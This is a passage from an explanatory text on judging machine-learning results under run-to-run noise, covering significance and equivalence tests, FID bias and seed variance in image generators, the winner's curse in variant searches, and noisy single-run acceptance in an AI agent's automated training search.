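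A one-sided test counts only results in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. That is fair if the team decided beforehand to treat a worse result the same as no difference. The choice doesn't change the conclusion here, since all three p-values stay below 0.005 when doubled. The bell-curve assumption matters more. A one-sided permutation test that uses only the order of the six scores cannot give a p-value below 0.05, so the smaller p-values depend on the bell-curve assumption and the small scatter. The gaps are more than five standard deviations, which makes seed luck a very unlikely explanation at this size and training length. The results at the other four sizes come from single runs.

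### The probability that one run beats another

The share of matched runs that A wins estimates the probability that one run of A beats one run of B. Bouthillier and colleagues base a decision on it, without using the average gap:

1. Calculate the share of matched pairs that A wins.
2. Redraw the pairs with repeats many times, recalculate the share, and take the middle 95% as the interval.
3. If the lower end is 0.5 or less, draw no conclusion, because noise could explain the result.
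4. If the upper end is 0.75 or less, treat the difference as too small to matter.
5. Otherwise, conclude that A is better.

If the scores follow a bell curve and both recipes are equally noisy, a run of A scores higher than a run of B 75% of the time when A's average is 0.95 standard deviations higher. With a standard deviation of 0.55 points, that is a difference of about half a point.

To test the criterion, they simulated pairs of algorithms with 50 data splits each, using the variances from their five tasks:

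| Decision rule | False alarms | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each, fixed threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of winning, threshold 0.75 | about 5% | about 30% |

In a simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues, comparing averages of 50 runs missed more improvements than comparing single runs. Both comparisons used a fixed threshold of about two standard deviations, chosen to match the typical size of published improvements. A single pair of runs can pass it by luck. An average of 50 runs varies little, so it passes only if the true gap is about two standard deviations, which means that the better model wins 92% of the time. Requiring a gap of twice the pooled standard deviation has the same flaw. They note that a t-test differs from a comparison of averages only in setting its threshold from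 the variance and the number of runs. Their simulation is therefore a good argument against fixed thresholds, but not against t-tests.

"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" recommends 29 runs per recipe. This number comes from a formula that allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a recipe that wins 75% of comparisons. The formula is for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Comparing matched pairs of runs gives only 29 comparisons, so it has less power. A has to win at least 20 of the 29 pairs for the lower end of the confidence interval for its winning rate to be above 0.5, and a recipe with a true winning rate of 75% does so about 83% of the time.

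If A wins 20 of 29 pairs, its share is 69%. This is below the 75% threshold, but A still meets the criterion because the interval extends above 75%. Meeting the criterion therefore shows that A is better and that a 75% winning rate is possible, but not that A's rate is that high. The criterion is also unsuitable for a handful of runs. If A wins three pairs out of three, every redraw gives 100% and the criterion is met, but A would win all three by luck one time in eight even if the two networks were equally good.

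### Comparing everything a network outputs

Two networks can have the same accuracy and still differ in how confident they are. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, compared the full set of outputs instead of a single score. They trained 1,600 small networks, with different seeds, to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 photographs. For each of 8,000 test photographs, they subtracted each network's output for one class from its output for the other. The sign of the difference gives the network's answer, and its size reflects the network's confidence.

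The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two such sets of numbers by plotting a curve for each, showing the share of values below every possible value, and measuring the largest vertical distance between the curves. With 4,000 photographs on each side and a 1% false-alarm rate, the formula that Banerjee and colleagues use allows a distance of up to 3.6 percentage points. On a large test set, even trivial differences exceed the limit. Banerjee and colleagues therefore measured how much of a network's output they had to discount before its curve matched the average curve of 800 networks.

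They used this measure to find how many networks an ensemble needs to represent the recipe reliably. Among ensembles of three, 77% matched the reference after they discounted at most 5% of the outputs. The share was 89% for ensembles of five and 100% for ensembles of 30. The ordinary test would have required about 100 networks.

The method can show that a change to the recipe altered the networks' confidence even if accuracy stayed the same. But it ignores which photograph produced which output, so two networks could disagree on many photographs and still match. It also doesn't show which of two networks is better.

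### Several datasets

Testing on several datasets adds evidence, but a handful of datasets has the same limits as a handful of runs. Demšar (2006), as cited by Bouthillier and colleagues, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and treats each dataset as one observation. Machine-learning papers typically use three to five datasets, and with five the smallest possible p-value is again 0.0625. Dror and colleagues (2017) instead propose accepting a method only if it improves on every dataset, after correcting for the number of tests. This works for a few datasets but becomes very strict for many.

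Shoeb and colleagues compared TG-IES with ordinary training in eight settings, and in seven of them the interval for the accuracy difference includes zero. Combined, the settings give stronger evidence of a difference. The average difference is negative in all eight, and if the method made no difference, all eight would agree in sign less than 1% of the time. The average drop in accuracy is 0.39 points. Two settings on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, account for half of the total drop, so the average depends heavily on which datasets the researchers include. Six of the eight settings use the CIFAR-10 test set, so the results are not fully independent.

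### What a null result permits

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are consistent with a true gap of zero, but they are also consistent with every other value inside the confidence interval, so a comparison should report the interval. Shoeb and colleagues compared TG-IES with the same rival version in two networks. In the 18-layer network, the average accuracies were identical, and the interval for the difference was −1.09 to 1.09. In the 121-layer network, the difference was 0.04 points, and the interval was −0.21 to 0.28. Neither difference is significant, but if half a point is the smallest gap that matters, only the 121-layer result rules out a gap that large.

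An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. The team sets a margin, the largest gap it would ignore, and runs two one-sided tests to rule out that A is better than B by at least the margin or worse by at least the margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the team can claim that A and B are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference between A and B lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

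Monea and colleagues ran an equivalence test on their two control designs, which differed in loss by only about 0.001. With a margin of 0.01, the p-value was 0.0034, which supports equivalence. They justified the margin by noting that it was smaller than the gaps they had measured to the other designs, so they may have chosen it after seeing the results. A margin is more convincing if researchers set it in advance.

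Three runs were enough there because the margin was about four times the run-to-run standard deviation. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence takes about

runs per recipe ≈ 17 × (standard deviation/margin)²

Showing that two training recipes score within a given margin of each other takes about as many runs as detecting a gap the size of that margin. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, a team needs about 18 runs of each recipe to show that the two are within half a point, and about 70 to show that they are within a quarter of a point.

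## Comparing image generators

Unlike a classifier, an image generator has no right answers to count, so it is usually scored with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large batch of generated images with a set of real ones. FID comes out too high when either set is small. Teams also often measure the noise from sampling but leave out the noise from training, because drawing images from a trained generator takes far less compute than training it.

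### What FID measures

To calculate FID, a program runs every image through Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and keeps 2,048 numbers from one of its last layers. These numbers, or features, depend on the shapes, textures and objects in the image. For the real and the generated images separately, the program then works out the average of every feature and a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features rises and falls together. The score is

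FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

- μ_r and μ_g are the lists of feature averages for the real and the generated images. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences.
- Σ_r and Σ_g are the two covariance matrices.
- Tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.
- The power ½ is a matrix square root, the matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself.

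With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 in real images, and 5.5 and 1.5 in generated ones, FID is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, where the second 0.25 comes from the generated images varying less than the real ones.

A score of zero means that the averages and covariances of the features match, though the images could still differ in other ways. The formula fits a bell curve to the Inception features, but they don't follow one. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) points out that the features are never negative and that about 2% of them are exactly zero.

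### Why a small set of images raises the score

Take a perfect generator, whose true FID is zero. Any finite batch of its images has slightly wrong averages and covariances, and because FID can't go below zero, every such error raises the score. If there are d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the expected score of a perfect generator measured on N images is about

d/N + d(d + 1)/(4N)

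The first part comes from the averages and the second from the covariances. With one feature and 100 images, the total is 0.015. With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, it is about 21, of which the averages contribute only 0.04. The covariances contribute most of the total in the second case because the number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

Inception features vary much less than this and many move together, so the real bias is smaller. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured it for seven ImageNet generators. They estimated each generator's true FID from 300,000 images with a bias-corrected method, then checked how far the ordinary score was from it:

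| Generated images | Average error of the ordinary FID | Spread of that error across the seven generators |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.13 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.06 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The same generator's FID score is about three points worse with 10,000 generated images than with 50,000. Two FID scores are comparable only if both use the same number of generated images and the same real images.

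Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal this bias, because the score barely changes between repetitions. *Demystifying MMD GANs* compared CIFAR-10's training photographs with its test photographs, which come from the same source and should score close to zero. With 10,000 images, the FID was about 8.1, with a standard deviation under 0.5. In a simulation with 5,000 features and 100,000 samples, Chen and colleagues' estimates averaged 37.9 when the true value was 5, with a standard deviation of 0.014.

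### When the bias changes the ranking

The bias differs between generators, so it does not fully cancel in a comparison. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that the bias is approximately K/N, where K depends on the generator. A generator whose features vary more has noisier averages and covariances, and so a larger K.

Suppose A has a true FID of 2.00 and a K of 30,000, while B has a true FID of 1.97 and a K of 33,000. On 50,000 images, A scores 2.60 and B scores 2.63, so A wins although B is better. On 200,000 images, B would win with 2.135 to A's 2.150.

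Chong and Forsyth saw a reversal like this between two generators trained separately with the same architecture. One scored better at some image counts and the other at others, with ties in between. They concluded that nobody should compare generators by FID at any fixed number of images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* also constructed an example in which FID with 50,000 images reliably gives the wrong order.

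For current generators scored on 50,000 images, the problem looks milder than that. The errors for Chen and colleagues' seven generators had a spread of only 0.03, so the biases of two of them would typically differ by about 0.04. That difference can reverse the order of two models a few hundredths apart, but it can't explain a gap of half a point. With 10,000 images, the typical difference is about five times larger.

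### Two ways to deal with the bias

*Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which has no bias on average. It uses the same Inception features but compares images in pairs. The similarity of two images with features x and y is

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

where x·y multiplies the two lists of features entry by entry and adds up the results. Then

KID = average similarity of two real images + average similarity of two generated images − 2 × average similarity of a real and a generated image

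Each term in KID is a plain average over pairs of different images, so a small sample doesn't make it too high or too low on average. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, KID was practically zero with 2,000 images. But individual KID scores are noisy, and Chong and Forsyth think this is why few researchers have adopted KID.

Chong and Forsyth's own answer was to keep FID and estimate what it would be with unlimited images:

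1. Generate 50,000 images.
2. Calculate FID on 15 random subsets, with sizes spaced evenly from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. Plot the scores against 1/N and fit a straight line.
4. Read off the line's value where 1/N is zero.

If a generator scores 11.2 on 25,000 images and 10.6 on 50,000, a line through those scores plotted against 1/N, where N is the number of images, reaches 10.0 at 1/N = 0. This is the estimated score for an unlimited number of images. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this extrapolation cut the average error from 0.63 to 0.14 at 50,000 images and from 3.59 to 0.21 at 10,000.

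The method fails when the bias doesn't follow a straight line in 1/N, which happens when there are too few images for the number of features. In the simulation with a true value of 5, the extrapolated score was −9.1, which is impossible for a distance. Chen and colleagues devised a correction that brought the average score in that simulation to 4.9. It was also the most accurate method on the ImageNet generators with 50,000 images, but its error was 102 with 10,000. With that few images, they recommend fitting a curve instead of a straight line, which gave an error of 0.14.

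### Small reference sets

The real images also add bias, and generating more images can't remove it. A set of 500 real images can vary in at most 499 independent directions, so its covariance matrix shows no variation in the other 1,549. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) measured the bias from real and generated images for groups of patients with far fewer than 2,048 images each. The bias from the real images was 1.47 times as large as the bias from the generated ones. With equal numbers of real and generated images, generating unlimited images would therefore remove only about 40% of the total bias.

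Extrapolating from 150 images recovered only 36% of the gap to the full-sample score, because the bias was rising about three times as steeply there as the fitted line assumed. The researchers kept the uncorrected scores as their main result. They also found that the bias was nearly the same across groups, so comparisons at equal image counts are more reliable than the individual scores.

*Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* (2026) extrapolates its scores from sets of 200 to 2,000 images, all below Chong and Forsyth's minimum of 5,000, where a straight-line fit is hard to justify. It also pools the images from all runs and seeds before scoring them, so each method has only one score and readers can't see how much the runs differed.

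KID is a better choice than FID when there are only a few hundred real images, but the score still depends on which images happen to be in the set, just as results on a small test set still depend on its examples however many runs are done. If the reference images are also the training images, both scores reward copying, and a generator that had memorised all of them would score almost perfectly.

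### Twenty-five trainings, ten samplings

Correcting the bias gives a more accurate score for one trained network, but a retrained copy would still score differently. Dufour and colleagues measured this variation using SiT, a transformer that turns noise into images. SiT is trained by flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion training and also mixes fresh noise into the images at every step. They trained 25 SiT-B/2 networks with the same recipe for 400,000 steps on 256 × 256 pixel ImageNet images. They then generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each network, using a different sampling seed for each set, and scored all 250 sets against the same real images.

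The 250 scores averaged 34.74. The best was 33.59 and the worst 35.69, a gap of 2.10 from seeds alone. Scores from ten samplings of one network had a standard deviation of 0.137, while the 25 networks' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.438, 3.2 times as large.

Sampling the same network more times barely reduces the noise. The score from training a network once and sampling it once has a standard deviation of about 0.46, and averaging ten samplings lowers it only to 0.44. A team that trained one network and sampled it ten times would report a 95% interval of about ±0.10, which would contain the training recipe's average score less than one time in five.

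### Where the training noise comes from

Dufour and colleagues then trained about 25 networks for each of three sources of chance, varying only that source:

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full spread |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the loss | 0.336 | 77% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 67% |
| Batch order | 0.221 | 50% |
| All three | 0.438 | 100% |

The variances of the three sources add up to 129% of the variance when everything varies, so the sources overlap, but much less than in Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, where any single source produced nearly the whole spread. Fixing one source would reduce the noise a little here. The order of the rows is uncertain because 25 runs leave each standard deviation uncertain by about 14%. Loss noise and initial weights could easily swap places, and the evidence that loss noise matters more than batch order is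 borderline. Dufour and colleagues found the same order on four other measures of image quality, but they used the same networks, so this adds little independent evidence.

Image generators differed most from classifiers in a control experiment. Dufour and colleagues trained 24 networks with identical seeds for all three sources of randomness, so that only rounding differences between graphics processors remained. The final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, so these were different networks. Yet the standard deviation of their average FIDs was only 0.047. Averaging ten samplings with a standard deviation of 0.119 would alone produce a standard deviation of 0.038, which leaves about 0.03 for the rounding after subtracting variances.

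Rounding alone produced most of the spread in Summers and Dinneen's classifiers but not in SiT, and Dufour and colleagues don't explain why. This difference suggests that pairing by seed could work better for these generators than for classifiers, provided the change to the recipe disturbs training as little as rounding does. However, Dufour and colleagues' grid of initial weights against data and noise, described in the section on pairing, shows only moderate agreement once the data and noise change.

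### Larger networks and longer training

The noise might have been a symptom of a smallish, half-trained network. Dufour and colleagues therefore trained 19 to 25 networks at each of four sizes for two million steps and scored them every 100,000 steps. To compare networks with very different FIDs, they used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. At the end of training the results were:

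| Size | Average FID | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-S | 41.1 | 0.31 | 0.74% |
| SiT-B | 23.3 | 0.29 | 1.24% |
| SiT-L | 14.8 | 0.25 | 1.72% |
| SiT-XL | 14.5 | 0.20 | 1.42% |

Across all network sizes and checkpoints, the coefficient of variation of FID ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. Training longer lowered the standard deviation, but it lowered the average FID by nearly the same proportion. Bigger networks did not have a lower coefficient of variation.

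The band is less universal than its 76 measurements suggest, because they come from only four sets of networks, each scored 19 times. SiT-L's coefficient is more than twice SiT-S's, and with about 20 networks in each set, that difference is too large to be chance. For a team with its own recipe, 1.3% is only a starting guess.

### Tuning the guidance for each network

Most published image generators use classifier-free guidance. At each sampling step, the network makes one prediction with the class label and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them by an amount called the guidance scale. More guidance usually gives clearer but less varied images, and the best scale differs slightly from network to network.

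Dufour and colleagues searched for the best scale separately for every combination of network and sampling seed, using about 14 FID calculations each. Each calculation used 50,000 images, so one score required about 700,000. The average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4, and the coefficient of variation between networks fell from 1.26% to 0.67%. Retraining still had 1.9 times the effect of resampling.

Tuning also changed which networks looked best. The rank correlation between the 25 networks' guided and unguided scores was 0.73, and eight networks moved by five places or more. A team that picks a network by its unguided FID but publishes guided images may therefore pick the wrong one. The reduction in variation was also specific to the measure used for tuning. When the researchers rescored the same guided images with features from DINOv2, another image network, the coefficient of variation was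 0.94%, compared with 0.86% before tuning.

The best learning rate also depended on guidance. Dufour and colleagues trained about 400 networks for 100,000 steps each, using ten learning rates, four sizes and ten seeds. Without guidance, FID kept improving up to the highest learning rate, where three of ten SiT-S networks and one of ten SiT-XL networks failed to train. With tuned guidance, the best rate was lower, and the scores at three neighbouring rates were too close to separate. For SiT-B and SiT-L, using the rate chosen without guidance made the guided FID 8% to 12% worse. A team should therefore tune with the score it intends to report.

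### What a lucky seed is worth

A difference in FID can also be expressed as training time. For each size, Dufour and colleagues took the score that the unluckiest network reached after two million steps and found when the luckiest network first matched it. The luckiest network needed about four fifths of those steps at the two smaller sizes and 55% for SiT-L. For SiT-XL, the paper gives half in the main text and 55% in a table. So if a paper reports a 1.3-fold training speed-up from one run of each recipe, luck alone could account for it at the larger sizes.

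These figures compare the best and worst of 19 to 25 networks. The best and worst of 25 are typically about three and a half times as far apart as two networks chosen at random, so the speed-up between an ordinary pair would be much smaller.

It is also hard to spot the lucky network early. The networks' ranking at 200,000 steps had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.61 with their final ranking, depending on size, and the correlation was still only 0.65 to 0.81 just past the halfway point.

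### How large a gap has to be

Dufour and colleagues give three thresholds for a believable gap. They call any gap below 1.3% inconclusive in their summary, advise practitioners to use a 2% threshold, and in the section on network size ask for a gap of 3% to 4% before reporting a gain without repeated runs.

The right value for two single runs follows from the spread of a difference, which is √2 times that of one run. At a coefficient of variation of 1.3%, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than this only 5% of the time:

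1.96 × √2 × 1.3% ≈ 3.6%

At SiT-B/2's average of 34.7, this is a gap of about 1.2 FID. The lower thresholds let through many false alarms:

| Gap between two single runs | How often one recipe produces a larger gap by luck |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | 48% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 4% | 3% |

Two models trained with the same recipe therefore typically differ by about 1.3%. A gap under 2% can reasonably be dismissed, but a gap just over 2% is not enough to believe a result. The paper describes its strictest threshold as twice the coefficient of variation, which would be 2.6%, but the 3% to 4% it states is the better guide. The limit also depends on the recipe, and with the final coefficients in the table above it would be 2.1% for SiT-S and 4.8% for SiT-L.

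Detecting smaller gains requires training multiple networks per recipe. At SiT-B/2's noise level, the planning formula gives about 25 networks per recipe for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% gain. Tuning guidance for each network lowers the noise, which would reduce this to about eight, if the gain is still 1% under guidance.

Dufour and colleagues note that published methods are often only 0.1 FID apart. They calculate that at an FID of 15, a single network's score has a 95% interval of ±0.38. They say that narrowing this to ±0.1 takes 25 networks, but their formula gives 15. That interval is for one recipe's average, and comparing two recipes takes more networks. A 95% interval of ±0.1 for the gap between them takes about 30 networks per recipe, and an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.1 takes about 60 per recipe.

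### Error bars that leave out retraining

Error bars on FID usually come from repeated sampling. In *Shiva-DiT*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sped up existing text-to-image generators by teaching them to skip part of the computation for less important regions of the picture. One version, which keeps about 90% of the regions, scored an FID of 12.15, compared with 13.22 for a fine-tuned network that skips nothing. To test run-to-run stability, they regenerated images using the same five sampling seeds for both networks. The standard deviation of FID ranged from 0.07 to 0.27 across configurations, and the faster network had the lower FID with all five seeds, each time by more than three standard deviations.

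This is good evidence that one trained network beats the other, and the researchers accurately describe it as a check against sampling noise. But they didn't retrain either network, so the error bars don't cover differences between training runs. If fine-tuning were as noisy as SiT's training, the gap of 1.07 would be about 4.6 standard deviations of the difference between two runs, and the result would very likely hold after retraining. That is a guess, because the 1.3% comes from networks trained from scratch on another dataset. Retraining each network once or twice would have tested it.

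*Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) computes its error bars differently, but they also leave out variation between training runs. The researchers bootstrapped the images, drawing 49,000 generated and 49,000 real ones in each of ten resamples. With only ten values, the ends of the 95% interval are nearly the lowest and highest. Sampling with replacement also duplicates some images and drops others, which biases every score upward. The bars are reasonable for comparing guidance settings on one trained network, which is how the researchers used them.

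Whether accounting for sampling noise is enough depends on the claim, as it did for classifiers. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) improved an existing ImageNet generator's FID from 2.07 to 1.55 by changing only how they drew images from it. Both scores come from the same weights, so training luck can't explain the gain. They then retrained with further changes and reached 1.36. Training luck affects this second result, but the 12% improvement is well above the differences it produced in SiT.

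### Reporting the lowest of several scores

Some papers calculate FID several times and report the lowest value. *Multidimensional Adaptive Coefficient for Inference Trajectory Optimization in Flow and Diffusion* (2024), for example, uses the lowest of three calculations per experiment to reduce random variation, which it estimates at about ±2%.

The lowest of three FID scores varies a little less than a single score, but the average varies less still. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of three has a standard deviation of 0.75 and the average 0.58. The lowest score is also biased, falling below the expected score by an average of 0.85 standard deviations for three scores and 1.54 for ten. For a SiT-B/2 network, where sampling has a standard deviation of 0.137, reporting the lowest score therefore improves FID by 0.12 with three samplings and 0.21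 with ten, even though the network is unchanged.

The gain from reporting the lowest of three scores mostly cancels when a paper treats every method the same way, but not when it compares its own lowest score with another method's single score from an earlier publication, or when one method's samples are noisier than the other's. Dufour and colleagues also found that their 25 networks ranked differently by lowest score than by average score. A team that has already calculated three scores can easily report their average and standard deviation.

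### Other scores, other generators, small datasets

All the training-noise figures so far come from one family of networks, one training method and one dataset, and nearly all of them use FID with Inception features. Dufour and colleagues rescored the 25 SiT-B/2 networks with five other measures:

| Measure | Coefficient of variation between networks | Training spread divided by sampling spread |
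|---|---|---|
| FID, Inception features | 1.26% | 3.2 |
| FID, DINOv2 features | 0.86% | 4.8 |
| Precision | 0.67% | 1.1 |
| Density | 1.19% | 1.4 |
| Coverage | 0.78% | 1.1 |
| Recall | 0.39% | 0.28 |

Precision is the share of generated images whose features lie close to those of some real image, and density counts how many real images each generated image lies close to. Coverage and recall both measure the share of real images that have a generated image nearby. Coverage defines "nearby" using the distances among the real images, which never change, while recall uses the distances among the generated images, which change with each new sample.

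For precision, density and coverage, sampling noise is nearly as large as training noise, so repeated sampling helps more than it does for FID. Recall doesn't distinguish the 25 networks. Averaging ten samplings reduces the sampling spread to 1/√10, or about 0.32, of its original size, so a ratio of 0.28 is consistent with all 25 networks having identical recall. A measure with a low coefficient of variation isn't necessarily better at detecting improvements, because a real gain may also change it less.

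The 1.3% may also not apply to very low scores. Chong and Forsyth sampled one generator with an FID of 4.33 fifty times and got a standard deviation of 0.041, or nearly 1%, from sampling alone. For a generator with an FID of 14.61, it was 0.058, or 0.4%. Sampling noise doesn't shrink in proportion to FID, so it could be a larger percentage of the score for generators that score around 2.

Evidence on other kinds of generator is thin. Chong and Forsyth trained 12 generative adversarial networks, an older kind, for each of three ways of drawing the input noise, and scored each network 50 times with the extrapolated FID. The method that spaces the random inputs more evenly gave clearly less variation between training runs at both image sizes. Its average score was better at the smaller size and about the same at the larger one. For text-to-image models, Dufour and colleagues expect that the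 noise may be different but did not measure it, and the five samplings in *Shiva-DiT* don't measure it either.

They didn't measure small datasets either, and the percentage from ImageNet is a poor guide to them. Bias makes up more of the score on small datasets, so the same training noise would be a smaller percentage of it. A team with a few hundred images can usually measure its own noise, since short training runs on small images take little compute. It could train ten generators with each recipe, draw the same number of images from every one, and compare the ten average KIDs of one recipe with the ten of the other. Even a hundred real images kept out of training make a better reference set than the training images.

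## Picking the best of many variants or seeds

Reporting the lowest of several FID scores makes a generator look better without changing it. Trying many variants of a recipe and keeping the one with the best score has the same effect. The winning variant may be good, but its score is also partly due to a lucky run, so on average the score overstates the variant's quality, a bias called the *winner's curse*.

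The winner's curse gets its name from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. When oil companies bid for leases on Alaska's North Slope in 1969, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

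### How much luck the best score contains

Suppose a team tries K variants of a recipe, none of which has any effect, and trains each one once. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the average height of the best of K scores drawn from a bell curve as 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. For a recipe whose runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that works out as follows:

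| Useless variants | Best score above the average (standard deviations) | In points | Chance that at least one beats a single baseline run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 94% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 99% |

A team that picks the best of 16 useless variants will therefore see an average gain of 0.88 points. If it retrains the winner with new seeds, the average gain is zero. Training every variant five times would cut the false gain to 0.40 points, but it would take 80 runs instead of 16.

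Real searches often produce less bias than this. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) followed automated searches on 58 classification datasets and compared choosing by test score with choosing by validation score from the same candidates. Choosing by test score raised reported accuracy by 0.11 points with 2 candidates and 0.27 points with 80. The usual rough formula for K candidates, the standard deviation times √(2 ln K), gave 1.30 points for 80. One reason for the gap is that the formula overestimates the bias, giving 1.67 standard deviations for K = 4 instead of 1.03. Another is that the study measured the gain over a candidate already picked by validation score, whereas the formula measures it over the average candidate.

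### A lucky baseline hides real gains

A lucky baseline run has the opposite effect, because it can hide a real improvement. Suppose recipe A averages 90.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and its only run scores 90.8%. About one run in 18 would score that high or higher. The team then tries a variant that averages 90.5% with the same standard deviation. A single run of the variant will beat 90.8% only 27% of the time, but it would beat a baseline score of 90.0% in 84% of cases. If the team tries four such variants, all four will score below the baseline run 28% of the time.

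When a search compares each new variant with the best score so far, that score is likely to be inflated by luck. After a baseline and 16 variants that are truly no better or worse, the best score is on average 1.8 standard deviations too high. A variant that is truly one standard deviation better will beat it only about one time in four. Rerunning the current best with new seeds and comparing later variants with the average of those runs avoids this problem.

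### Ten thousand seeds

Picard measured how much a team could gain just by choosing a seed. He trained a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%, so two runs of the same recipe could differ by 1.82 points. Training for twice as long with 500 seeds raised the average to 90.70%, but scores still ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%.

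Scanning far fewer than 10,000 seeds also inflates the result. With a standard deviation of 0.23, the best of ten runs is on average 0.35 points above the mean, over two fifths of the gain from the full scan. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.37 to 0.46 points, although all the runs of each network started from the same pretrained weights.

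He concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better, because the spread stayed the same once training had converged. Jordan's split-half test suggests that in long training, most of a good seed's advantage comes instead from a lucky match with the test images.

A team can also search seeds without meaning to. Every small change to the code disturbs training about as much as a new seed does, so a researcher who tries 50 tweaks has in effect tried 50 seeds. Picard makes the same argument about the whole field. Major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers are more likely to accept those with high scores. He argues that this selection probably overstates many published results, though he doesn't claim that the methods don't work.

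### The expected best of n runs

Sometimes the best run is the one that matters, because a company may train several networks and deploy the one that does best on validation data. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, proposed a fair way to report it. A team that trains 50 networks will usually have a better best run than a team that trains five, so they suggested estimating what each recipe would achieve if everyone trained the same number, n, and picked one by validation score. If the scores follow a bell curve,

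expected test score of the chosen run = average + ρ × standard deviation × c

The average and standard deviation are calculated from the test scores, and ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores. The constant c is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.163 for n = 5 and 1.539 for n = 10.

How much picking the best run helps depends on the correlation between validation and test scores across runs. Bajgar and colleagues trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension network 370 times, each with fixed settings. The correlation was 0.10 for one and 0.18 for the other, so picking the best of several seeds on validation data hardly improved the test score. With a correlation of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.55 points, choosing the best of five runs adds 0.06 points on average. When they varied the reading network's settings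 at random, the correlation rose to 0.83, and the chosen run's expected accuracy rose from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with five and 63.5% with twenty.

The team can also compute the estimate directly from m runs, without assuming a bell curve. They order the runs from worst to best validation score, weight run j's test score by (j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ, and add up the results. Suppose recipe A's five runs, in that order, have test scores of 90.0, 89.4, 90.2, 90.8 and 89.6. For n = 2, the weights are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, and the estimate is 90.05, compared with 90.8 if the team had reported the highest test score.

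This score removes the advantage of making more runs, but it is still an estimate from a few runs and needs a confidence interval. Authors also have to choose n, and they can pick a value that favours their own method. The calculation assumes independent runs, so it doesn't apply to a search in which each trial depends on the results of earlier ones.

### When an AI agent does the search

AI agents have made that kind of search much easier. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small program in which an agent improves the training code of a language model on one graphics processor. The loop has four steps:

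1. The agent edits the training file.
2. The program trains a network for five minutes.
3. It measures the validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the network needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better.
4. If the score is better than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it undoes it.

Karpathy's setup allows about 100 experiments in a night, and each is judged on a single run. In one of his published sessions, the loss fell from 0.998 to 0.970. In that session, the result of a warm-up change did not reproduce, and switching to seed 137 didn't help.

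Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, show that a check accepts a useless change half the time if it trains both versions once and requires no minimum gain. In their training runs, such a check accepted a change that only renamed a variable 8 times out of 20. They also report a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte for one port of autoresearch, which is more than the total improvement of 0.028 in Karpathy's session. The port may be noisier than the original, so this doesn't show that the improvement was luck.

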